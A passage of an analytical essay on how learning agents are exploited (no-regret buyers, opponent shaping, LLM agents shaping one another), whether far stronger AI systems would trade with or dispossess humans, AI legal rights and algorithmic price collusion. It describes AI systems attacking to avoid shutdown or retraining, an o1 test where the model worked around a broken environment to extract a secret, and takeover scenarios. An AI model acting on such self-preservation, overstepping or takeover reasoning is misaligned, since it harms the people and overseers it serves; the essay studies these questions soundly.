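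Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extended the theorem to any number of buyers whose values come from the same distribution. With several buyers, the seller must also get each item to whoever values it most. He divides the game into phases. In the first half of each phase he runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so that honest bidding is profitable and builds up a good record. In the second half he runs the same auction but adds a large surcharge for the winner. Cai and colleagues call their auction "fairly impractical" and offer it as a benchmark for what a seller could achieve.

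Braverman and colleagues consider the objection that a sensible person would presumably stop paying $1 for something worth 50 cents long before the game ended. They reply that this is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. A bidder who meets a high price after 300 free rounds can't tell whether it will last.

They also leave open whether being exploitable always hurts the buyer. In the example, the simple scheme leaves her with $75, half the $150 she would have gained at a fixed price of 25 cents. But a fixed price of $1 would have earned the seller the same $150 and left her with nothing.

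### Better rules for the buyer

The simplest defence is never to bid more than the item is worth. The seller can still exploit the buyer's averages, but less. His best plan is to accept only high bids at first and lower ones later. Suppose he always sells for a bid of 50 cents and accepts 25 cents only after round 200. When the item is worth $1 to her, bidding 50 cents earns her 50 cents a round from the start. Bidding 25 cents would earn 75 cents a round, but only from round 201, so its total does not catch up until the last round. She therefore pays twice as much as she needs to for 400 rounds. The seller earns $175 in all, the most he can get in this example from a buyer who never overbids.

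A stronger defence removes the seller's advantage over a fixed price. When the item was worth 25 cents, the buyer left after 100 paid rounds. Had she done the same when it was worth 50 cents, the total for that value would have been $100 instead of zero. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also makes this comparison, so that the buyer has no regret about failing to act as if her value had been lower. A seller facing this algorithm can earn no more than the best fixed price would bring him, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds. The result also holds with several such buyers.

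This is close to an older idea called swap regret. For each option, the learner checks whether some other option would have done better in the rounds in which she chose it. The street trader might find that she chose well on the days she sold ice cream, but should have sold ice cream on the days she sold umbrellas. In the auction, checking swaps between bids would not be enough. When the buyer's value is 50 cents, she bids $1 in all 600 rounds, and replacing that bid with no bid throughout gains her nothing. She has to compare her bids with what she did at other values.

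In a repeated game where the learner's payoffs stay the same, having no swap regret protects her strongly against exploitation. Each option she uses is, on average, about the best reply to the opponent's moves in the rounds when she used it. The opponent's overall result is therefore an average over these groups of rounds, in each of which he used some mixture of moves and she replied well to it. In none of them can he do better than if he had announced his best mixture at the start and stuck to it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved this in 2019. They also found games in which an opponent can do better than that against a mean-based learner.

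These defences stop tricks that depend on changing the terms over time, but they don't protect against terms that are bad from the start. If a seller charges $1 in every round, the buyer gains nothing but has no regret of any kind.

No-regret learning can also make cooperation impossible. Suppose a no-regret learner plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. If tit-for-tat's moves had stayed the same, she would have earned 2 points more by defecting in each round when both cooperated, and 1 point more in each round when only she did. To have no regret, she has to stop cooperating almost entirely. Tit-for-tat then defects too, and she earns about 1 point a round instead of 3. Swap regret has the same flaw, because both measures leave out how her moves affect what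 the other side does next.

### Shaping what an opponent learns

In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account that its opponent is learning and chooses its own behaviour partly to influence what the opponent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method for this, known as LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how two agents play, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their payoffs. An ordinary or "naive" learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

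*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the next step a naive opponent would take, and η is its learning rate. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can work out how a change in its own play would alter the opponent's next step.

Suppose, for example, that the first agent never cooperates after the other has defected, and cooperates with probability *r* after the other has cooperated. By cooperating, the other agent gives up 1 or 2 points in this round and gains 3*r* or 4*r* in the next. If *r* is above 2/3, the gain exceeds the loss whatever else happens, so a naive learner drifts towards cooperation. The first agent has a reason to raise *r* if it foresees this drift, but none if it ignores the other's learning.

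At *r* = 1, the shaper plays tit-for-tat, and once both sides cooperate, each gets 3 points a round. The shaper can also stop at *r* = 0.7. The learner still does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2.1 points a round and the shaper 3.6. Much like an extortion strategy, this rewards cooperation just enough to keep it going. The learner still does better than it would with another naive learner, since two naive learners usually end up defecting and get 1 point each. If two shapers both try to stop at 0.7, they soon stop cooperating and also end up with 1 point each.

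In the experiments in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing something like tit-for-tat, while naive learners defected. LOLA agents also earned the highest average returns in a tournament against other learning methods. In a game about collecting coloured coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player, LOLA agents mostly left each other's coins alone, while naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents still learned to cooperate when they had to infer the opponent's parameters from its play, though less reliably. The paper also describes LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner, and as probably exploitable itself unless it is a best reply to itself.

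Cooperation between naive learners can break down even if it starts well. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studied agents that can see each other's policies. Some began with a policy of usually simulating the other agent and cooperating if it would cooperate. Pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA learners, which account for how their opponent learns, both cooperated at first. The LOLA learners went on simulating each other, but the naive learners drifted towards defection.

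Two LOLA agents cooperate partly by luck, because each wrongly assumes the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This mistake can push them away from outcomes where ordinary learners would settle. Cooperation between shapers is therefore a result for particular games, and no theorem guarantees it in general.

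Later methods do not use the formula. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), introduced in a 2022 paper, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how to play it. The paper reports that M-FOS exploited naive learners, and that in the prisoner's dilemma it did so by discovering an extortion strategy. It also reports that two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other.

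*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapted this approach to language models. The models played three repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies (where one side's gain is the other's loss) and chicken (where each side does best to stand firm while the other gives way). In the baseline, two naive models played 20-round games and adjusted their parameters after each game. In the main test, one model was a shaper, which adjusted its parameters only after the other had updated several times, so it could learn how its play affected the other's learning. The shapers steered naive models into outcomes that the shapers could exploit.

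The victim in that experiment was retraining on the results of its games with the shaper. A model deployed with fixed parameters does not face this particular danger. But an agent that keeps notes on past deals and acts on them is also learning, and a regular counterpart could in principle shape what it writes down.

### How large the gap has to be

The seller with the free items needed little capability because he knew the buyer's method in advance. An exploiter who has to work out an opponent's pattern from its moves needs more capability, and game theorists have studied how much more in games such as matching pennies. In that game, each player shows heads or tails. The stronger player wins $1 from the weaker if the coins match and pays her $1 if they don't. If the weaker player chooses at random, both players average zero.

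Theorists often model a player with limited capability as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Grim, for example, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting forever. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. They proved that a player without such limits can hold any finite automaton down to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself, in the long run. A machine that makes no random moves has a security level of −1 in matching pennies, so it eventually loses every round.

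Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied games in which the stronger player has limits too. The weaker player may choose her machine at random, but the machine makes no random choices during the game. Suppose she tosses a coin 1,000 times and builds a machine with 1,000 states that plays the results in order, over and over. Her opponent's machine has a million states.

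A given plan has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of guessing at least 600 of the sequence's 1,000 tosses correctly. The opponent's machine can start a run through the sequence in any of its million states, and each starting state amounts to a different plan, so the chance that at least one plan guesses that many is below 1 in 400. If none does, the opponent guesses fewer than 60 per cent of the tosses correctly in every run, however long the game goes on.

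The general theorem covers every repeated zero-sum game. If the weaker machine has *n* states and the stronger has *Q*(*n*), the advantage per round disappears as *n* grows, provided that

ln *Q*(*n*)/*n* → 0.

Any fixed power of *n* satisfies this condition, so a stronger player with *n*² or *n*³ states gets no lasting gain. But an exponential advantage is enough. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows that in a game with two moves, slightly more than 2ⁿ states let the stronger player hold the weaker one's payoff close to what she could guarantee without randomising.

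For a machine with 1,000 states, 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits. But a computer with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, so the stronger player needs only a little more than 1,000 bits, or about 125 bytes. He records the first 1,000 moves, sees that they repeat, and wins every round after that. The theorem therefore protects the weaker player only while her pattern is too long for the opponent to record. In practice she can do better by tossing a fresh coin in every round, which is safe against an opponent of any size. Ben-Porath's machines cannot do this.

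A player whose memory grows slowly can also protect herself against an opponent who remembers the whole game. According to *Growth of Strategy Sets*, she can guarantee the payoff that random play would secure if at each round *t* she remembers at least the last *K* log *t* rounds, for some constant *K*. Her memory only has to double between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

Neyman extends the protection to games that are not zero-sum. A player gets at least about her security level in every equilibrium if no opponent's machine is exponentially larger than hers. This is a weak guarantee, because in an ordinary sale the other party could meet it and still take the whole joint surplus.

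### Blackmail by the weaker player

In games where both sides can gain, a limited player can sometimes turn her limits to her advantage. Gilboa and Samet, in a paper subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak", consider an unlimited player facing a connected automaton, one that can get from any of its states to any other, so that no early mistake is permanent. The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, which is to find out how the machine works and then play the best reply. This does at least as well as any other strategy against every such machine. But whoever chooses the machine can predict that he will adapt to it, and can choose one to which his best reply suits her.

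Suppose the two play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The weaker player's machine repeats a cycle of two cooperations and one defection as long as the stronger player cooperates in every round. If he deviates, it defects five times and then restarts the cycle. If he complies, he gets 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2, while she gets 3, 3 and 5, an average of 3.67. The table compares complying with his alternatives, assuming that he defects during the punishment, which is his best move then.

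| Stronger player's plan | His payoffs in one cycle | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 3, 3, 0 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Defect in the first round | 5, then 1 five times | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Defect in the second round | 3, 5, then 1 five times | 1.86 | 1.14 |
| Defect in the third round | 3, 3, 1, then 1 five times | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Complying is his best plan, and mixing it with the others lowers his average. She needs all five punishments, because with four he would also average exactly 2 by defecting in the second round of every cycle. Her machine has eight states, so it fits into three bits of memory, and the stronger player can't average more than 2 against it, however much he reasons. He still gets more than his security level of 1, and the pair's total of 5.67 is close to the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation, but most of the gain goes to the weaker player.

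The machine is an exact example of Schelling's point that stubbornness can be more useful than skill in a negotiation. It doesn't need to convince anyone that it will carry out its threats, because it can't do anything else.

The stronger player can adapt to its opponent's rule only if it can discover that rule, by reading the program or observing its play. Observation can be very slow. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player makes a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the other player chooses to defect. With 20 states, the combination is 19 moves long, and for any search method there is a combination that will not come up in the first 524,288 rounds. A limited player who wants its opponent to comply with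 its rule should therefore choose one that is easy to learn.

Experimenting is also risky if the machine may punish a player forever for something he did early on, as Grim does. Fortnow and Whang call such strategies vengeful. Against one, he may ruin his prospects before he knows what he is facing. This is why Gilboa and Samet's result requires a connected machine. The blackmailer's machine qualifies because it stops punishing after five rounds.

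For a weaker party to blackmail the stronger player with this machine, the stronger player must also care enough about the future. If he values each round at less than about 0.88 times the one before, he does better to take 5 points in the second round and accept the punishment.

The most important condition is that nobody can rewrite the rule. If the machine's owner could replace it, the stronger player might gain by refusing to cooperate, as the target of an extortion strategy might. Over twelve rounds of defection, he would lose only 4 points, while the owner would lose 34. A rule written in software is easy to inspect, but its owner can usually replace it overnight.

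The weaker player therefore benefits from being unable to change course. A highly capable agent that ran the same eight-state machine and gave up control of it would gain just as much. The advantage of being limited is that others have less reason to suspect a bluff. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013) studies a milder version, in which people gain by following a rule of thumb across many different situations when their opponents may observe that they do so. A shopkeeper who never haggles loses a few sales but saves time, because customers who know his rule don't try to bargain.

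### Why it fails in zero-sum games

None of this helps the limited player in matching pennies. Fortnow and Whang attribute the difference to whether she can reward and punish the stronger player. In a round of the prisoner's dilemma, he can get at most 5 if she cooperates and at most 1 if she defects, so she can influence how he plays by making her cooperation depend on it. In matching pennies, he can win $1 whether she shows heads or tails, as long as he knows which she will show. She therefore can't reward or punish him, and any pattern in her play only helps him win.

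For the same reason, he can experiment to learn her pattern without fear of punishment. Fortnow and Whang show that he can learn to beat any finite automaton in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size, compared with exponentially many for the combination lock.

Whenever the buyer who learned from averages paid less than her value, the sale created a surplus, so the game was not zero-sum. She could refuse to buy, but her rule never made her do so in response to a high price until the running total reached zero. Suppose she had followed an equally predictable rule of always buying at 10 cents or less and never at a higher price. A seller who knew this and could not hold out until she gave in would have done best to charge 10 cents in all 600 rounds. He would have earned $60, and she would have kept an average of $240.

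## Whether a far stronger agent gains by trading with a weaker one

The buyer who never paid more than 10 cents kept most of the surplus because the seller still did better by selling to her than by refusing. A weaker party has this kind of leverage only while the stronger one gains something from dealing with it. The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 how an agent that does everything better can still gain by trading with a weaker one. His argument, known as comparative advantage, now features in a debate about whether people could support themselves by trading with far more capable AI systems.

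### The argument from comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour a strong agent can make 100 units of computation or 100 of food, while a weak agent can make 1 unit of computation or 2 of food. The argument that they should trade has four premises.

1. Each agent has limited time, so making more of one good means making less of the other.
2. The agents give up different amounts. A unit of food costs the strong agent 1 unit of computation and the weak agent only half a unit.
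3. Each wants what the other can supply, and arranging the trade costs less than the two of them gain from it.
4. If they don't trade, each works alone and keeps what it has.

Both therefore gain at any exchange rate between 0.5 and 1 unit of computation per unit of food. At 0.75, the weak agent spends its hour making food and trades the 2 units for 1.5 units of computation, which is 0.5 more than it could have made itself. The strong agent also gains 0.5, because it gives 1.5 units of computation for food it would have had to forgo 2 units to make.

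These gains don't depend on the size of the strong agent's lead. If it became ten times better at making both goods, it would still give up 1 unit of computation for each unit of food it made, and each side would still gain 0.5.

But a gain of 0.5 is only 1/200 of what the strong agent makes in an hour. It would need 72 seconds to make the food itself and needs 54 seconds to earn the payment, so the trade saves it 18 seconds. At the lowest price the weak agent could accept, the trade would save it 36 seconds. If the strong agent needs more than 36 seconds to give instructions, check the food and arrange delivery, the trade isn't worthwhile for it at any price the weak agent could accept.

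The gain is larger if the strong agent improves unevenly. Suppose it can now make 1,000 units of computation in an hour but still only 100 of food. Getting 2 units of food from the weak agent then frees it to make 20 more units of computation, instead of 2. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a more capable AI system may gain more from trading with people, because it gives up more output for each minute it spends on routine work. Yet the food saves the strong agent only 72 seconds, or 2 per cent of its hour, and whatever it gives in exchange reduces that saving.

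A strong agent can gain more by trading with many weak agents than with one. If it wants 50 units of food an hour, it can make them itself and have 50 units of computation left, or buy them from 25 weak agents at 0.75 units of computation per unit of food and have 62.5 left. But if hundreds of weak agents compete to supply those 50 units, the price falls towards 0.5, at which the weak agents gain nothing.

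### Why people don't trade with ants

Trade can fail because dealing with the weaker side is too difficult, even when that side has a lot to offer. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing pests off crops and looking for leaks inside walls. We can kill ants and take their crumbs, but we can't force them to do this work. Grace is responding to people who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humanity and point out that we don't trade with ants, by which they usually mean that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't simply take.

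She estimates that a colony of a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day, and guesses that $5 would draw it away from foraging. For that money it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a person costs about $35 an hour for light cleaning. The trade fails because nobody can tell the ants what to do or that they will be paid, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise for five minutes. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they don't face this obstacle.

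This reply to the ant comparison is good, and it is strongest when the stronger side wants work done, because forced workers have little reason to work well. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* applies the same reasoning to a case where people are the stronger side. It cites research on slavery and serfdom to argue that an economy built on unfree AI labour would grow more slowly than a free one.

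Grace also points out that even an unskilled creature can be useful by moving out of the way. If we could tell ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey, or for their lives, both sides would gain. The honey would benefit the ants, but sparing them is a benefit only against a baseline in which we kill them, so on most accounts of coercion that proposal would be a threat. People who accepted such a "trade" with a powerful AI system could gain by surviving and still lose their homes.

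She concedes that ants can do many things people can't, and that people may eventually have no skills that AI systems lack. She expects that to take a while, since a system can become very powerful before it can do everything people do.

### When taking pays better

Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than working alone, but the strong agent may also be able to take what the weak agent owns.

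Suppose the weak agent grows its food on a plot of land. Covered in solar panels, the plot would power 3 more units of computation an hour for the strong agent, which gains only 0.5 from buying the food. Better terms can't close the difference. Even if the weak agent handed over all its food for nothing, the strong agent would save only 2 units of computation. Taking the plot pays better than trading if

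*v* − *c* > *g*,

where *v* is what the plot yields per hour, *c* is the hourly cost of seizing and holding it, and *g* is the gain from trade.

The strong agent could also rent the plot. At a rent of 2 units an hour, it would gain 1 unit an hour, and the weak agent would earn more than the 1.5 it got by selling food. But the strong agent would do better by taking the plot, unless law or resistance would reduce its gain from doing so by more than 2 units an hour. Without that deterrent, the weak agent has to hope that the strong one cares about its welfare or objects to theft.

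A strong agent that never steals may still leave a weak one unable to survive. If the weak agent is a tenant, the strong one can outbid it for the plot, because the plot is worth 3 units an hour to the strong agent and only 1.5 to the tenant. The tenant can then make only 1 unit of computation an hour, which buys at most 1 unit of food from the strong agent. If it needs 1.5 units of food to survive, it starves, even though every trade was voluntary. If the weak agent owned the plot instead, it could rent it out and live on the income.

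Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, modelled the long run of an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace a person's work, and labour's share of national income converges to zero. The wage may be high if computing power is scarce, but nothing in the model ensures that it is enough to live on.

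### Justice towards the powerless

Philosophers have long asked why the strong should respect the property of the weak. Thomas Hobbes answered in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody is strong enough to be safe, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others. Everyone therefore has reason to want peace. Hobbes recognized that this reasoning has a limit, since he also held that irresistible power, such as God's, carries a right to rule without anyone's agreement.

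In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume dropped Hobbes's assumption of rough equality and imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply to them and they could own nothing. The creatures might be excellent farmers, and people might gain from trading with them through comparative advantage, but that might not stop people from taking their fields. Hume added that Europeans had imagined themselves to be this superior to the American Indians, and had abandoned the restraints of justice and even of humanity in their treatment of them.

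David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) bases morality on mutual advantage, deriving moral rules from what rational, self-interested people would agree to. The theory is attractive because it gives even someone without sympathy for others a reason to behave morally. Gauthier denied that the strong may set terms by threats. He imagined masters who stop whipping their slaves in exchange for a promise of voluntary service. Once the threat of whipping is gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, so an agreement that rests on past coercion won't last.

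That argument works only if the masters need willing service. A strong agent that wants land needs nobody's cooperation once it has taken it. Gauthier accepted that among unequals one party may gain most by coercing the other, and that his theory then gives that party no reason to stop.

Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), objected that such a theory fails the people who most need justice, and that its agreements last only as long as the balance of power behind them. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), traced the problem to confusing the people who choose a society's principles with the people those principles are for. She argued that animals and people with severe disabilities can be owed justice even if they cannot bargain, because their claims rest on their dignity, whatever they can offer in return.

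Barry and Nussbaum are convincing about what the weak are owed. But a theory of impartial justice restrains an agent only if the agent cares about justice or others can make it comply. Gauthier's theory is more useful for predicting what a purely self-interested strong agent would do, and it predicts that the weak would fare badly.

### The case against relying on trade

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so big. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up only about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to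 asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which he can afford but won't pay for something he doesn't want.

People could not easily earn the $77 either. Even if Arnault valued a biscuit at more than that, he would buy it from the cheapest seller. Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic, which he illustrates with two countries that make hot dogs and buns, but he objects that it assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the labour of the people on it. Trade would protect Earth's sunlight only if people could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence values than the superintelligence could.

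This leaves the possibility that a superintelligence would be content with less than the whole Sun. Yudkowsky replies that companies train AI systems to solve hard problems, which teaches them persistence. In a security test of OpenAI's o1, the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and made it output the secret. If a system settled for a small solar panel and left everyone alone, its makers would consider it a failure and build another.

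Because Earth receives such a tiny fraction of the Sun's output in Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence would also gain little by taking that sunlight. If a conflict lost it even a billionth of its energy, it would lose more than it gained. The argument therefore holds only if the superintelligence can ignore human resistance almost completely. One that can enclose the Sun probably could, since finishing the enclosure would cut off Earth's sunlight without an attack. Keeping people alive would also take little energy. Yudkowsky calculates that about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep every human body running, so survival would depend almost entirely on whether the superintelligence wanted people to live.

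### The case for legal rights

Salib and Goldstein agree that trade would not restrain an AI system that could defeat humanity without any loss to itself and needed nothing from humans. They focus on systems that might win or lose a fight with humanity, and they expect such systems to be around for a long time.

Under present law an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner gains by shutting it down or retraining it, and the system gains by acting before that happens. This can be illustrated with a game in which "attack" means trying to disempower the other side for good. Each cell of the payoff table gives people's payoff first.

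| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People don't attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

One response would be to exploit AI systems less harshly, for example by giving them a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. A system would accept this only if it got more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would accept it only if they kept more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no division meets both, because together they require more than 4,000. People might also withdraw the right later, since it leaves them with less.

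Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts could enforce thousands of these small exchanges. They could not enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because no one would be left to bring the suit after a breach. In the model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack.

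This result is less secure than it looks because it holds only if both sides discount future gains very little. With a discount factor of δ, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but if δ is lower than this, no number of exchanges is enough. With one exchange a day, both sides would have to value a gain a year from now at more than 80 per cent of the same gain today.

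The model also counts the proceeds of trade repeatedly but those of an attack only once, although captured chips and power stations would go on producing. In the land example, seizing the plot yields 3 units an hour and buying food yields 0.5. If seizing the plot involves only a one-off loss, a more patient agent has more reason to seize it rather than trade.

Salib and Goldstein make a stronger argument from the losses that war would cause. If war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and the two sides were equally likely to win, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than 40 per cent. Fighting would also end future trade. But these losses protect the weaker side less as the gap in power grows. If an AI system would win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect 98 per cent from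 fighting, so people could keep at most about 2 per cent by negotiating. To keep war destructive for AI systems, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose, which might hurt AI systems much more than people.

Even when peace pays better, each side will attack if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay the same. A side should then keep the peace only if it thinks the probability that the other will too is above one half. If trade is worth 10,000, that probability only has to be above one sixth. Legal rights could help by showing AI systems that people intend to trade.

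The most serious danger of the proposal is that an AI system could use its earnings to become powerful enough to win a conflict with people. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, with loss of property as a possible penalty. They also argue that rights don't make conflict more likely, but this depends on their model's premise that conflict is almost certain without rights. If people can keep control of AI systems, or train them to accept being shut down, granting rights could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

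### What the disagreement turns on

Yudkowsky expects different resources to be scarce than Salib and Goldstein do. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It does every job better than people, but never has enough chips. People don't consume chips, so the system gains by hiring them to look after its servers and paying them in vaccines or energy. If it is short of energy instead, every worker uses up some of the resource it needs most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then gain by seizing the world's power supply and letting people starve. Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which collects all the Sun's light, is in that position. Salib and Goldstein hope that a capable system would overcome an energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, but Yudkowsky expects it to find a use for any energy it can get.

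They also disagree about how long conflict with people would cause a system serious losses. Grace's point about ants matters most during that time, since a system that can't easily replace or defeat people has a reason to pay for their work. In her essay, she gives no reason to think this period will last and doesn't compare the value of people's work with the value of their land.

Even a superintelligence that needed nothing from people might have another reason to respect property. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract under which AI systems would own their weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) and the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that this contract would protect them from each other as well as from people. A system that fears a stronger rival would then benefit from a general rule against taking from the weak. But superintelligences could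 respect each other's property and still take from people, much as colonial powers recognised one another's claims to land where other people already lived.

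## Cooperation among peers that harms outsiders

Superintelligences that respected each other's property while taking from people would be cooperating well with each other at people's expense. Companies that fix prices do the same to their customers. Collusion is cooperation, at the expense of others, among parties who are supposed to compete. A cartel is a group of sellers who collude, usually by agreeing on prices or dividing up customers. Exclusion is a broader idea that means keeping somebody out of a group, a deal or its benefits, and many harmless groups do it.

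### Cartels, unions, standards bodies and buyers' clubs

Suppose two ferry companies each charge $10 for a crossing and then agree to charge $15. Passengers who still travel pay $5 more, and those who would have paid only $12 stay home. The agreement is a Pareto improvement if only the companies are counted, but it harms passengers and reduces total surplus.

A buyers' club also excludes outsiders from its discount. But if the discount comes from ordering a full lorry load instead of ten small deliveries, the members are sharing a saving they created, and outsiders pay the same as before. A club that included nearly every buyer could force the price down by threatening to buy nothing, which would make it a cartel of buyers.

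Standards that make plugs fit sockets benefit people outside the body that sets them, but members can also use a standards body to shut out competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit packed a standards association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code.

Unions are the hardest case because they stop workers who would otherwise compete for jobs from undercutting each other's wages. Competition law in many countries exempts them anyway. The usual justification is that a single worker, like the employees in Milinski's extortion experiments, bargains with an employer who can replace her. A union can bring wages up to what competing employers would have paid. If it pushes them much higher, some of the harm falls on people who can't get hired. So excluding others isn't enough to make a group a cartel. It matters more whether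 its members gain from something they create together or at the expense of outsiders who have no good alternative.

### When a cartel holds

Each member of a cartel would like the others to keep their prices high while it charges slightly less and takes their customers. Suppose *n* equal sellers offer identical goods, and together they can earn a monopoly profit *M* per round, which they divide equally. If anyone undercuts, all return to competition and earn nothing from then on. A loyal member's share is worth

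(*M*/*n*)/(1 − δ),

where δ is the discount factor. A member who undercuts by a cent earns almost *M* once and nothing later. Loyalty therefore pays if (*M*/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *M*, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to sustain a cartel, four need 3/4 and ten need 0.9. If the monopoly profit is $1,200 a month and the discount factor is 0.8, each of four sellers gets $300 a month. That share has a present value of $1,500, so none of them gains by undercutting the others to take the full $1,200 once. With six sellers, each share is worth only $1,000 and the cartel fails.

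The formula overstates how hard it is to sustain collusion when the goods are not identical. A seller that undercuts the others then wins only some of the customers, although its rivals' later price cuts also hurt it less. In the simulated market described below, which has four such sellers, the required discount factor is a little over 1/2 instead of the formula's 3/4.

Software helps a cartel mainly by responding faster. If rivals take a time τ, measured in years, to notice a price cut and respond, the undercutter has the whole market for that long. With *D* as the discount factor for a year, the condition becomes

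*D*^τ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Suppose the sellers think there is only an even chance that their market will exist in a year, and *D* is therefore 0.5.

| Time rivals take to respond | Largest cartel that can hold |
|---|---|
| One year | 2 sellers |
| Three months | 6 |
| One month | 17 |
| One day | 527 |

According to *Institutional AI* (2026), automated repricing lets sellers compete at machine speed and links monitoring to retaliation. Repricing programs are already common on Amazon's marketplace. But there is little reason to expect a cartel of 527 sellers, because the condition establishes only that cheating would be unprofitable once they had all settled on a price, and they might never do so. Software that monitors published prices also won't detect a private discount to a large customer.

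### One fast seller and one slow one

Unequal technology can raise prices even without a cartel. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. They then modelled competition between such firms.

Two sellers with no costs illustrate their mechanism. Each sells 12 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. In the second row of the table, one seller sets its price first, and the other's software responds with the price that earns that second seller the most.

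| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.0 | $32.0 |
| One responds to the other | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.1 | $33.2 |
| A perfect cartel | $6.00 | $6.00 | $36.0 | $36.0 |

The slow seller knows that the fast seller's software will respond to any price cut, so a cut would win it fewer customers than before. It therefore charges more, and the fast seller sets a slightly lower price. Both earn more than they would with equal technology because buyers pay more, but the fast seller gets most of the gain. An earlier version of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* states more generally that all firms can obtain higher prices if one of them adopts superior technology.

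Field evidence is mixed on whether a seller that changes its prices quickly can raise margins on its own. In a study of German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose when both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

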